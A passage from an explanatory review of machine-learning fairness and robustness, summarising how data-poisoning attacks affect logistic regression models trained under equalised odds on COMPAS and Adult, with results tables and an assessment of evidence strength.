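In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds records to the training data but does not change the test inputs. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether enforcing equalised odds makes a classifier easier to harm this way. They trained logistic regression models on COMPAS and measured accuracy and fairness on clean test records, averaging over 100 runs. Their epsilon is the number of added records per clean record and is unrelated to the RFGSM budget.

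In the more limited version of the attack, the attacker can only choose which real records to add, without changing their features or labels. When the attacker added one record for every five clean ones, the accuracy of the fair models fell nearly to the level of always predicting the more common label, about 61% here. Models without a fairness constraint lost noticeably less accuracy, even though Chang and colleagues attacked them with a method designed for such models.

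The poisoned data also made the fair models less fair. The next table shows the fairness gap on test data when the attacker added one record for every ten clean ones. The gap is the larger of the differences between the groups' error rates, calculated separately for each true label:

| Largest gap allowed in training | Gap without an attack | Gap after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 |
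| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The attack exploits a very small subgroup. Members of the minority group with its less common label made up 7.2% of the 2,111 clean training records, or about 150 people. An attacker who adds one record for every ten clean ones can add 211, and the strongest attack put most of them in this subgroup. Equalised odds gives this subgroup's error rate as much weight as that of a much larger one. The fair model therefore has to fit the added records, which lowers its accuracy on the majority group. A model without the constraint does not have to fit the added records, and its accuracy on them was close to zero.

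The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data. Chang and colleagues removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify, which raised accuracy from about 67% to 94%, and then added those records to the pool the attacker could choose from. But adding hard records at random did little damage, so the attacker's choice of records mattered. The same pattern appeared on Adult, where they removed only 10%.

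*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) presents a poisoning attack designed to make models as unfair as possible. On several datasets and kinds of model, it increased unfairness more than earlier attacks did, with a similar or slightly larger loss of accuracy. This confirms that an attacker can make a model less fair by tampering with its training data, but the paper does not test whether fair training makes a model more vulnerable.

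Poisoning results also cannot confirm the RFGSM result, because a model may give too much weight to a few corrupted training records and still have very few inputs close to its decision boundary.

### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing fairness makes correct predictions easier to flip | Tran and colleagues, with RFGSM on images | Limited: one study with a weak main attack and no known replication. Rivas and Frank found no such effect after PGD training |
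| Adversarial training widens gaps | Xu and colleagues, with PGD on CIFAR-10 | Strong for image classes, mixed for protected groups |
| An attacker can target fairness | *To be Robust and to be Fair*, with PGD on four datasets | Strong that such attacks work, moderate that robust fairness also protects accuracy |
| Poisoned data harms fair models more | Chang and colleagues, on COMPAS and Adult | Good for logistic regression under equalised odds, but on filtered data |
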